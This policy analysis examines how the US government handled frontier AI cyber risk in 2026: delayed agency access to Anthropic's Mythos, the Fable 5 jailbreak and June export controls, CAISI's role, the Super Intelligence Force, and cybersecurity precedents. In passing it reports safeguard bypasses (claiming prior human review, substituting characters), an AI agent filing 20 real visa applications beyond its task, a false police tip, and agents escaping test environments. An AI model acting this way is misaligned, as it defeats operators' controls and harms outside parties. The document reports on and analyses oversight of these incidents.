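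The meeting was quick, but Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, points out in Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* that it produced no rules, written record or public statement. If hackers later break into one of the banks involved, its shareholders could argue that the board ignored a warning from two of the country's top financial officials, and neither side would have a record of what the officials said. Shah suggests that financial regulators and CISA agree on when to call such meetings and give everyone who attends a confidential summary. Agencies could do this without putting any one of them in charge of AI.

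CISA still couldn't use Mythos two weeks after the announcement. Axios reported on April 21 that the NSA had the model and that CAISI was reportedly testing it. The Treasury was negotiating for access, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials negotiating on behalf of civilian agencies.

Agencies had trouble finding out who was in charge of agency access to Mythos. The federal chief information officer, who works at the Office of Management and Budget, emailed them that the administration was preparing safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version" of Mythos to them. A spokesperson for the same office then told Nextgov/FCW that it had no policy process on the subject and wasn't giving agencies access to anything. Nearly two months later, agency technology leaders still had no clear direction, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated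 agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported that CISA did not get full access until around June 10, about nine weeks after the announcement. Even the timing was confusing, because on June 11 Kelley (2026), in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, still described CISA's access as under discussion.

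The blacklist can't fully explain CISA's delay, because it didn't stop the NSA or CAISI. Staffing may have mattered more. CISA had lost many of its staff, Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million, and its acting director had told Congress that resources were "more limited than I would like." But Axios couldn't establish whether the agency's turmoil had slowed it down.

The third explanation is that no official had the job of deciding which agencies needed Mythos most. This seems to be the most important, given how many offices were negotiating separately and how long the confusion lasted. CISA did have a clear duty to defend government networks, and Anthropic had briefed it before the launch, but it had no way to use that duty to get access to a product that a private company controlled.

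The delay probably did harm. By early July CISA was using Mythos to scan government code, and two people familiar with the work told Reuters that the scans had already found a large number of vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal. Reuters couldn't find out how serious they were. If some were serious, the delay left them in government software for two months longer than necessary.

Other parts of the response worked fairly well. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. The government also tested Mythos on its own classified systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on June 11 that, according to the head of the NSA, the model had broken into "almost all" of them within hours. An official later confirmed the milder claim that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems,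 according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

The White House could influence who got Mythos even without a law. In late April it opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). On June 2, after several weeks of discussions with the government and others, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

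### The June export controls

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public with safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around the safeguards (a jailbreak) and told Anthropic.

The government learned of the jailbreak almost by accident, according to Herrera and Nolan. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, who had been leading the response to Mythos, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

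The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models, and Commerce set a 90-minute deadline. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter that restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision. Officials who reportedly weighed in included Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau and several White House aides. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

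Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify this. Anthropic argued that it was narrow and that people could get similar results from other models. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good." Administration officials insisted that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. CAISI's results might have helped outsiders judge who was right, but the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments that month.

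The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations to get Mythos, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. No published rule specified whether Anthropic needed permission to add organizations to the list, or which agency could give it.

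Commerce lifted the controls in stages. In late June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners," according to Fortune (2026). On June 30, Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. In his public explanation, Lutnick cited the export-control bureau's evaluation of the risk of "diversion," meaning that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

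If one agency had been clearly responsible, Amazon would have known where to report the jailbreak, and the agency's engineers could have checked how dangerous it was before anyone set a deadline. The agency might also have had a milder option than an export control that Anthropic could obey only by cutting off all its customers.

But CAISI and the export-control bureau are both in the Commerce Department, so Lutnick could have asked CAISI for advice without consulting another agency. So the division between departments can't explain why CAISI's tests counted for so little. Transformer attributes the decision to a "war of influence" among people close to the president. Bessent, who had passed the problem on, later joined the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, in pressing Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

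Hostility to Anthropic also only partly explains CAISI's marginal role. CAISI had little part in the administration's decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had much better relations with the White House than Anthropic did.

### CAISI's year

In 2023, the Biden administration set up the body now called CAISI. Lutnick renamed it two years later and presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security," but its work continued.

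In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became its director. Burns had moved across the country and given up a stake in Anthropic to take the job. The White House forced him out after four days, partly because of his ties to Anthropic. The government lost someone who knew Anthropic's models well in the same month it was trying to understand Mythos.

Fall replaced him, and on May 5 CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to SecureWorld, these and the renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered every major American frontier developer. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also allowed tests in classified settings, with help from the TRAINS task force.

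These tests sometimes made models safer. For example, in earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found that a user could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both problems. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can work when a company wants to cooperate. The total of 40 evaluations is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how often a test changed a model or delayed its release.

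The center's work then became much harder to follow. Later in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why, and in June the reports stopped. In August members of Congress began asking about the missing reports. Transformer noted that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for their new models listed vulnerabilities found by CAISI's British counterpart but none found by CAISI. CAISI might have found less or reported its findings privately.

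CAISI was also short of money. Beyond its $10 million from Congress, it had only about $5 million for the year, from a federal technology fund's loan. The think tank IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration assigned it in the AI Action Plan, and $26 million to do a minimal version. The White House had requested $27 million for the next fiscal year before Mythos came out, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to keep the center short of money.

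After Fall resigned, the head of NIST became acting director. On October 12 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed "coordination problems" with Commerce. But a senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, so the two may already have had a chance to fix those problems.

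The Associated Press described this arrangement as informal in a report that ABC News carried on November 8. The report relied on two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center, but said Trump had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

CAISI's lack of a statute made all of this easier. If Congress had required it to publish its assessments, for example, the administration would have needed a legal reason to stop publishing them. But a statute wouldn't have removed the hostility to Anthropic that lost Burns the job, and Congress would still have had to provide the money.

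The October plan could fix one of the problems from June, because CAISI's results would be more likely to reach the people making decisions. But the plan could also make it harder for staff to report that a model is dangerous when the White House wants it released. As long as CAISI's reports remain unpublished, Congress and the public would have little chance of noticing if this happened.

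## Can a White House coordinator take the place of an agency?

CISA waited about nine weeks for full access to Mythos while several offices negotiated separately with Anthropic. One official with the president's support could probably have ended the confusion in a few days, without a new law. Presidents often appoint such an official when a problem involves several departments, and the press usually calls that person a czar. An AI czar is a White House coordinator for AI policy.

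### What coordinators can and can't do

A coordinator can bring agencies together, find out why a task is late, and settle disputes. Senior White House staff can also speak for the president. For example, in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) presented NSM-25 on Biden's behalf as the country's first strategy for harnessing AI and managing its risks.

A White House coordinator can't issue a rule that binds companies, because Congress gives that power to particular agencies and their heads. A coordinator also can't fine a company or demand its records. The office's staff and money usually come from agencies or from the White House's general budget, and a president can close the office at any time.

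Congress may also have trouble questioning a coordinator. Department heads regularly testify, but close advisers to the president often refuse, and the Justice Department has long argued that Congress can't compel them. Courts have rejected this argument in individual cases, but the lawsuits lasted longer than most crises. Offices that only advise the president are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders can't use it to request their records as they can with an agency.

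After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush chose Tom Ridge to coordinate homeland security from the White House. In 2002 Ridge declined to testify formally about the budget for that work, and senators from both parties objected. By the end of the year Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security. Ridge became its first secretary, a job that came with legal powers and regular appearances before congressional committees.

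### The AI posts before October 2026

Biden's executive order of October 2023 created a White House AI Council, which included most of the cabinet. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, chaired it, and Ben Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI. The council's main job was to make sure that agencies carried out the order. In July 2024 the White House reported that agencies had so far finished every task on time. The White House was assessing its own work, but the report suggests that a coordinator can at least get agencies to meet deadlines.

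Reed and several other senior Biden officials also met AI developers, data center operators and utilities in September 2024, according to a White House (2024) summary. The White House then launched a task force on AI data centers. The council ended when Trump revoked the October 2023 order.

Trump's first AI czar was David Sacks, a venture capitalist whose formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. A January 2025 order, reproduced in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), gave Sacks, the science adviser and the national security adviser 180 days to write an AI action plan. Sacks worked part time and did not need Senate confirmation. The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also runs an office whose director needs Senate confirmation, as the House Science Committee (2026) noted in its briefing for a hearing on the plan. The committee could therefore expect to question at least one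 of the plan's authors.

Having a czar did not prevent the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which happened while Sacks was in the job. He had publicly attacked the company, so he was poorly placed to settle the dispute.

Sacks left in March 2026, and the post stayed empty for about half a year. In that time the government dealt with Mythos, imposed and lifted the June export controls, and negotiated the September accord. Both directives that Klare saw as a turn toward caution also date from these months. So the White House could act without a czar, but it divided the work among many offices. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists six offices and agencies as responsible for the voluntary framework alone.

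### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, gives its membership:

- Chair: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.
- Vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
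- Other members: Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.
- Outside advisers: David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

Riley's list does not include the secretaries of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, whose departments house CAISI, the nuclear laboratories and CISA. The June executive order had already directed the personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists, which may explain the choice of Kupor.

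The Force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has no statutory authority or budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders can use the staff of their own agencies, but all four trained as lawyers, so they will need technical advice. The think tank CNAS (2025) had warned that expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies.

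Under its charter, the Force must plan how to respond to threats that AI makes possible while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture." It must also report on AI's risks and opportunities, including how the government handles companies' disclosures of security breaches. Riley reports that the Force will then recommend how agencies can use their existing powers to respond better.

The charter therefore calls for protection against both AI threats and too much regulation. These aims can conflict, as the Atomic Energy Commission's two duties did. Clayton's public comments suggest that avoiding too much regulation might come first. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," and rejected a coordinated slowdown in AI development.

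The Force has 120 days to finish its report, starting from October 15, when it adopted the charter at its first official meeting, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report is therefore due around February 12, 2027.

At the same meeting, the Force agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability." The last area seems to include loss of control, which the June documents did not assign to any agency for commercial models. But the council only gives advice, so someone else would have to act on its findings.

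The charter's focus on existing powers could limit what the Force achieves. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account that the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. If the Force concludes that no agency can order a developer to stop using a dangerous internal model, better use of existing powers may not solve the problem.

### Reporting incidents to the Force

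The first case to get the Force's attention involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

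In October the Force's leaders told AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. They warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility. At the October 15 meeting, the Force put Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took charge of a working group on the September accord, which Trump has called "morally binding."

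A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published much more detailed guidance. They defined a control incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that undermine its operator's controls. This counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The agencies also defined near-misses and created channels for companies to report both. A company that follows the guidance will preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and look for the root cause before restarting the system.

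The guidance gives loss of control a clearer place in government than it had in June. But it is voluntary, so it neither requires companies to report nor gives any of the three agencies the power to stop a model.

The Force can't punish a company that reports late, but its requests may be hard to ignore because some of its members can. Ferguson's agency has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-evaluation nonprofit METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Hegseth's department can refuse to buy from a company, and Bessent chairs the committee that reviews foreign investment.

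A company might also hesitate to send a candid report to a task force whose vice chair is already investigating it. Hoefer points out that such a report, showing what engineers knew and when, would be valuable to a regulator or prosecutor. Aviation regulators address a similar problem with rules on how they may use voluntary safety reports, but only an agency with enforcement powers can dependably promise not to use them.

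Companies might also fail to notice an incident. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not detect it until late September. Even an official with full access to Anthropic's reports would not have known about the tip before then.

There is fairly good evidence that voluntary reporting leaves gaps. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI developers and the companies whose systems AI agents had breached. Existing reporting rules, including California's, did not reliably lead to independent investigations. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent failures on faulty test environments that older cybersecurity standards could have prevented, but thinks Congress could plausibly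 require incident reports.

### The Ebola coordinator

Supporters of a White House coordinator can point to the 2014 Ebola outbreak. That autumn, a man who had caught the virus in Liberia fell ill in Dallas, and two of the nurses who treated him became infected. One of them took a commercial flight after checking with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). On October 17, President Obama named Ron Klain, a lawyer and former chief of staff to two vice presidents, to coordinate the response.

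Klain had no medical training and did not take over the CDC's work. He got agencies to agree on plans and helped the White House win money from Congress, which approved about $5.4 billion for the agencies in December. When Klain left in February 2015, around 50 hospitals were ready to treat Ebola patients, and nobody had caught the disease inside the country since his appointment. Hospitals and health officials deserve much of the credit, and Klain may also have been lucky.

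Two days after Klain started work, the governors of New York and New Jersey announced mandatory quarantines for health workers returning from West Africa. The White House urged them to reconsider but could not overrule them. Klain's authority worked best with people who already had to take orders from the president.

The Ebola response was also easier to coordinate than AI policy would be. The CDC could rely on existing infectious disease laws, the military could build treatment centers in Liberia, and hospitals wanted federal advice. Klain needed to get these organizations to work together, while an AI coordinator may find that no agency has the necessary power. The outbreak also had a fairly clear end, so it mattered little that Klain's post disappeared after four months.

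### The drug czar

Congress created a permanent coordinator in 1988, when it established the Office of National Drug Control Policy. Its director, known as the drug czar, needs Senate confirmation and must send Congress a national strategy. The office also gives grants to areas with heavy drug trafficking, but it does not command the agencies that arrest smugglers or treat addiction.

The main tool of the Office of National Drug Control Policy is the power to review other agencies' drug budgets before they reach the president. In 1997 its director, Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Defense Department's request because he thought it was about $141 million too small. Unlike a complaint from an ordinary White House adviser, his objection had a basis in law, but he could not order the Pentagon to spend more.

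The statute has kept the office in existence but has done less to protect its influence. President Clinton cut its staff by more than 80 percent in 1993. In 2017 the Trump administration considered cutting its budget by about 95 percent, but Congress kept funding it. An office that depends on an executive order would probably not have survived, as the end of Biden's AI Council shows.

Over the same period, overdose deaths rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1990 to more than 100,000 in 2022. The spread of fentanyl explains much of the recent increase, and nobody knows how many people would have died without the office. But even a drug czar whose office was established by statute had to rely on agencies with other priorities and on methods that often did not work.

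### Speed against accountability

The case for a coordinator is strongest when agencies have the power to act but can't agree on who should use it, as with CISA's wait for Mythos. Passing a statute can take years, and agencies will often cooperate with someone who can take their refusal to the president.

Clayton has made a good start by this standard. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that he has received "mostly positive marks" in Washington, but that was two weeks after his appointment. The Force also has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions," according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Hegseth attacked Anthropic's leadership in April, while Bessent later helped restore access to its models. Clayton has no authority over either, so a serious disagreement would still go to Wiles or Trump.

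In June, the government acted about a day after learning of the Fable 5 jailbreak, so speed was not the main problem. A coordinator could have made sure that officials heard CAISI's advice before acting, but only Congress could have created some of the milder alternatives to export controls.

Informal power, however, is hard to challenge. If an agency orders a company to withdraw a model, the company can ask a court whether the law allows it. When the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to 120 companies in April, there was no formal order to appeal. A company may go along with such a request because it fears losing contracts or export permission, and the public may never learn why a product is late.

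A coordinator can also make it less clear who is to blame. An agency head can say that the White House made the decision, while the White House can say that it only gave advice. However, nobody held the post of AI czar from March to October 2026. A named chair is better than a vacant post, especially if the Force publishes its report and explains who should carry out each recommendation.

A coordinator seems useful for settling disputes and setting deadlines, but a poor substitute for an agency when a company refuses to cooperate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues that self-regulation can be effective if companies work with the government and other major stakeholders. That may be true of companies that want to take part, but the September accord has no penalties for those that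 stop.

### Giving the job to the intelligence chief

Unlike Sacks, Clayton already runs a government office. The Senate confirmed him in July, and he has staff, a budget and access to intelligence about foreign AI programs and attempts to steal American models. He also used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires companies to disclose information to investors. That experience should help him design a reporting system that companies will take seriously.

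But the laws behind Clayton's office let him coordinate spy agencies and influence their budgets, not license AI products or inspect developers. He now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Senators confirmed him more than two months before he got the AI job, so they could not question him about how he would do it.

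Americans have long been wary of giving intelligence agencies domestic work. The law that created the CIA denied it police powers, and some members of Congress still want tighter limits. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a proposal to restrict domestic activities at the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of Clayton's office. Coordinating AI policy is very different from spying on Americans, but incident reports could contain customers' conversations with a model. The Force would need clear rules on whether intelligence agencies can keep those conversations or use them for other purposes.

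Clayton also coordinates the NSA and other agencies that may prefer to exploit the software flaws a model finds instead of having them fixed. As chair of the Force, he would have to represent those agencies as well as the companies and hospitals that those flaws put at risk. Foreign customers might also avoid American models if they thought developers were sharing sensitive information with U.S. intelligence.

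Congress can call Clayton to testify as intelligence director, so part of the objection to czars does not apply. But the intelligence committees do much of their work in closed session. Officials there might explain a decision about a dangerous model to a few members of Congress, but not to the hospitals and banks that use the model.

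## What does the history of federal cybersecurity show?

Cybersecurity is probably the closest precedent for frontier AI. Private companies own most of the computer systems at risk, foreign governments attack them, and many federal bodies share the work of protecting them. Presidents and Congress have spent more than 20 years trying to decide who is in charge. They have tried a lead department, a White House coordinator, a specialized agency, and finally a coordinator established by law.

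### Who does what in cybersecurity

In *Clarity of Leadership Urgently Needed to Fully Implement the National Strategy* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, identified 23 federal bodies with cybersecurity roles. Federal policy also divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy and water, and gives each sector an agency to work with. The table shows the main roles.

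| Body | Main job | Power over private companies |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Defends civilian federal networks, coordinates protection of all 16 sectors, and works directly with eight of them | Little; it mostly offers help |
| NSA | Secures classified and military networks and studies foreign hackers | Little outside classified work |
| FBI | Investigates intrusions | Through criminal investigations |
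| Treasury, Energy, EPA and other sector agencies | Help companies in a particular sector, such as banks or water systems | Varies by sector |
| Regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission | Write and enforce security rules | Yes, over the companies they regulate |
| National Cyber Director | Coordinates the others from the White House | None |

How well the government can protect a sector depends partly on the laws Congress has already passed for it. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. The Transportation Security Administration already had legal power over pipeline security, and later that month it ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents.

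The EPA was in a weaker position with water systems. In 2023 it told states to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of these systems. Several states and water industry groups challenged the policy in court, judges put it on hold, and the EPA withdrew it.

### From a lead department to a coordinator

The Bush administration's *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* of February 2003 made the new Department of Homeland Security the main federal contact on cybersecurity, though other departments kept their links with particular industries. But Homeland Security couldn't give orders to the Pentagon or the FBI, and the strategy mostly relied on companies to protect themselves voluntarily.

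In December 2008 a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, called for a new White House office to lead work on cybersecurity. A few months later, experts on a panel that GAO convened also wanted the White House in charge. They said the office would need real authority, for example over budgets.

President Obama ordered a 60-day review soon after taking office. The reviewers found that many agencies had overlapping duties and that none had enough authority to settle conflicts between them. In December 2009 Obama appointed a White House Cybersecurity Coordinator.

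This gave agencies one person who could call them together, but the coordinator didn't get the control over budgets that the experts had recommended. In 2010 GAO found that the coordinator's authority was still developing. In 2013 GAO recommended that the coordinator write a full national strategy, with costs, milestones and a clear division of duties. The White House agreed that the existing strategy needed work but doubted that another document would help.

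In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management discovered that hackers had broken into background-check files on 21.5 million people. The office ran its own network, so a stronger coordinator might not have prevented the breach.

### 2018

In May 2018, about a month after becoming national security adviser, John Bolton abolished the coordinator's post, which no statute protected. The White House argued that fewer layers of management would make its staff more efficient.

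That September the White House published what it called the country's "first fully articulated cyber strategy" in 15 years, according to CyberScoop's *GAO criticizes rollout of two key Trump administration cyber initiatives*. National Security Council staff followed it with a plan that gave agencies 191 tasks. In 2020, GAO found that the plan had no goals or deadlines for 46 of the tasks and no estimate of the resources needed for 160.

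The plan named an agency to lead each task, but GAO couldn't tell which official was responsible for making sure the agencies did the work. Council staff said the coordinator's duties had passed to one of their senior directors, but didn't describe them. GAO suggested that Congress create a White House cybersecurity post.

In November 2018, Congress created CISA by renaming and reorganizing part of the Department of Homeland Security. The civilian side of cybersecurity now had a recognizable agency, with duties set by statute and a director who needed Senate confirmation. CISA could order other civilian agencies to fix their networks, but it still had almost no power over companies and none over the NSA or the FBI.

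Congress tried to fill part of this gap in March 2022 by directing CISA to require critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents and ransom payments. CISA proposed a rule two years later. As of July 2026, it had not issued the final version but planned to do so that September, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026).

### The Solarium Commission and the National Cyber Director

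Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the defense law for fiscal year 2019. Its members included legislators as well as officials from the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the FBI and the intelligence director's office. This mix probably helped, because the legislators could write the commission's ideas into bills themselves.

The commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020. It called for a stronger CISA, a permanent cybersecurity committee in each chamber of Congress, and a National Cyber Director in the White House. The director would advise the president and coordinate strategy but would not run any agency's daily operations.

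Congress created the director's post in the defense law for fiscal year 2021, twelve years after the think tank commission called for a White House cyber office. A national security adviser could no longer abolish the job, and senators could question nominees before voting on them. In *Federal Government Needs to Urgently Pursue Critical Actions*, GAO called the new post "an essential step forward" but warned that serious risks remained, including in agencies' supply chains and workforces.

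The statute did not ensure that the job stayed filled. The first director, Chris Inglis, resigned in February 2023, and an acting official ran the office until that December. GAO warned during the vacancy that the government was missing a key leader. The statute also didn't give the director sole charge of cyber policy in the White House. President Biden appointed a deputy national security adviser for cyber at the National Security Council, so for several years the White House had two senior cyber officials. By 2026 the director's office seems to have become more important than the council's cyber staff, at least on AI. Horizon notes that the council's cyber staff reportedly did not play a central part in drafting the June executive order.

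The director has little control over agencies' spending. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) found that the office was good at bringing agencies together and shaping strategy. The office could review agencies' cyber budgets, but it couldn't make them fill gaps or stop paying for the same thing twice. The report recommended that President Trump strengthen the office by executive order.

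Regulation is a good test of the director's influence, because federal law makes the director's office responsible for coordinating efforts to streamline cybersecurity rules. In its 2026 audit, GAO counted 117 such rules from 37 agencies. Forty-eight required companies to report incidents, including 15 in financial services. Companies told GAO that they sometimes had to report the same attack to several agencies, which left them less time to deal with it.

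GAO found only limited progress in simplifying the rules. A forum where regulators could discuss the problem had been inactive since late 2024. The White House published a new cyber strategy in March 2026, but by July it hadn't explained what the director and the agencies would each do. GAO sent the director's office questions in September 2025 and had received no answers by June 2026.

The office's silence makes it hard to know whether it lacked the power to do more or had other priorities. A lack of power was probably part of the problem. The director can ask regulators to agree on a common form, but many of them are independent commissions that don't have to follow White House advice.

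Ma and Montgomery also measured progress on the Solarium Commission's original 82 recommendations. The government had fully carried out 48 percent of them in 2024 and 35 percent a year later, the first substantial reversal since the yearly reviews began. They blamed, among other things, cuts to cyber diplomacy and science programs and unstable leadership at CISA and elsewhere. Congress showed no interest in creating the single cybersecurity committees.

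These percentages warrant some caution because Ma and Montgomery work for the commission's successor project and so have an interest in its recommendations. The percentages also measure laws, orders and other official actions, which don't necessarily lead to fewer successful attacks.

### CISA loses a third of its staff

Republicans had complained for years that CISA's work against online disinformation during elections singled out conservatives. Trump also resented CISA for contradicting his claims that the 2020 election was rigged, and he fired its first director, Chris Krebs, that November.

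In April 2025, *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people from CISA. By early June, about 1,000 had already left, nearly a third of the workforce, according to *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025). The losses extended beyond election work and included the head of a program that warned organizations about ransomware attacks.

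The administration has since sent mixed signals about CISA's staffing. In September 2026, CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). But the president's budget for fiscal year 2027 proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Members of both parties have worried about the cuts. Republicans in Congress have approved some and resisted others (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*).

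CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. Trump's first nominee withdrew after months of delay. On November 9, 2026, he nominated Michael LoSapio, a security executive at the software company Palantir. If the Senate adjourns without confirming LoSapio, Trump will have to nominate him again next year, when Democrats control it, according to *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak, 2026). One Republican and one Democratic senator plan to hold up the nomination because of LoSapio's remarks about the January 6 attack on the Capitol, according to *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

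The effect on the country's security is harder to establish, and apparently nobody outside CISA knows how much the agency can still do. Industry leaders and local officials told a senator that it had become less responsive, but this is a general impression, and some of them may simply have missed free services. In August, House Democrats asked GAO to study the cuts, and a month later they introduced a bill to make CISA assess its own workforce. LoSapio has promised the Senate an analysis of the gaps.

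CISA kept its statutory duties through all this, and the June 2026 executive order gave it more. But it became weaker on two of the five tests of ownership, having enough staff and having someone to answer for its work. It may also have lost access to information. Ma and Montgomery report that Homeland Security abolished a council that gave companies legal protection when they shared information with the government, and that companies then reduced their contact.

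The same thing could happen to a new AI agency, especially if its findings embarrassed a president. But spreading the work among several agencies wouldn't necessarily protect it. In August 2025 the intelligence director's office announced that it was closing its center for analyzing cyber threats, and a reorganization at the State Department scattered its cyber experts.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

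The comparison works best for AI-assisted hacking, because the computer systems at risk are mostly the same and the agencies in the table already have some responsibility for protecting them. It works less well for loss of control.

Officials had many cyberattacks to learn from. Civilian federal agencies reported 28,581 incidents in fiscal year 2019, and the FBI's complaint center recorded losses of more than $3.5 billion that year. Yet in 2024 GAO asked the National Cyber Director for better measures of whether the national strategy was working, and the office hadn't fully supplied them by August 2025. Measuring success against loss of control of AI would be much harder, because the known incidents are few and mostly minor.

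Several agencies also had their own reasons to work on cybersecurity. The FBI wanted to catch criminals, the NSA had military secrets to protect, and the Treasury was worried about banks. No agency has taken responsibility for loss of control over AI in the same way.

Quantum computing may be a closer comparison for loss of control. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and government secrets, but nobody is publicly known to have built one. In 2024 GAO proposed that the National Cyber Director's office lead preparations for this threat, and it repeated the proposal a year later, according to Nextgov/FCW's *National Cyber Director should lead quantum cyber preparations, GAO says* (2025). The office had existed since 2021, so creating a cyber coordinator hadn't settled who would lead on a related danger that had yet to cause harm.

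AI should be easier to oversee in one respect, because only a handful of American companies train frontier models. A fairly small agency could inspect them all if it had the legal power. CISA and the EPA, by contrast, have to reach about 50,000 community water systems, many of them too small to employ a security specialist.

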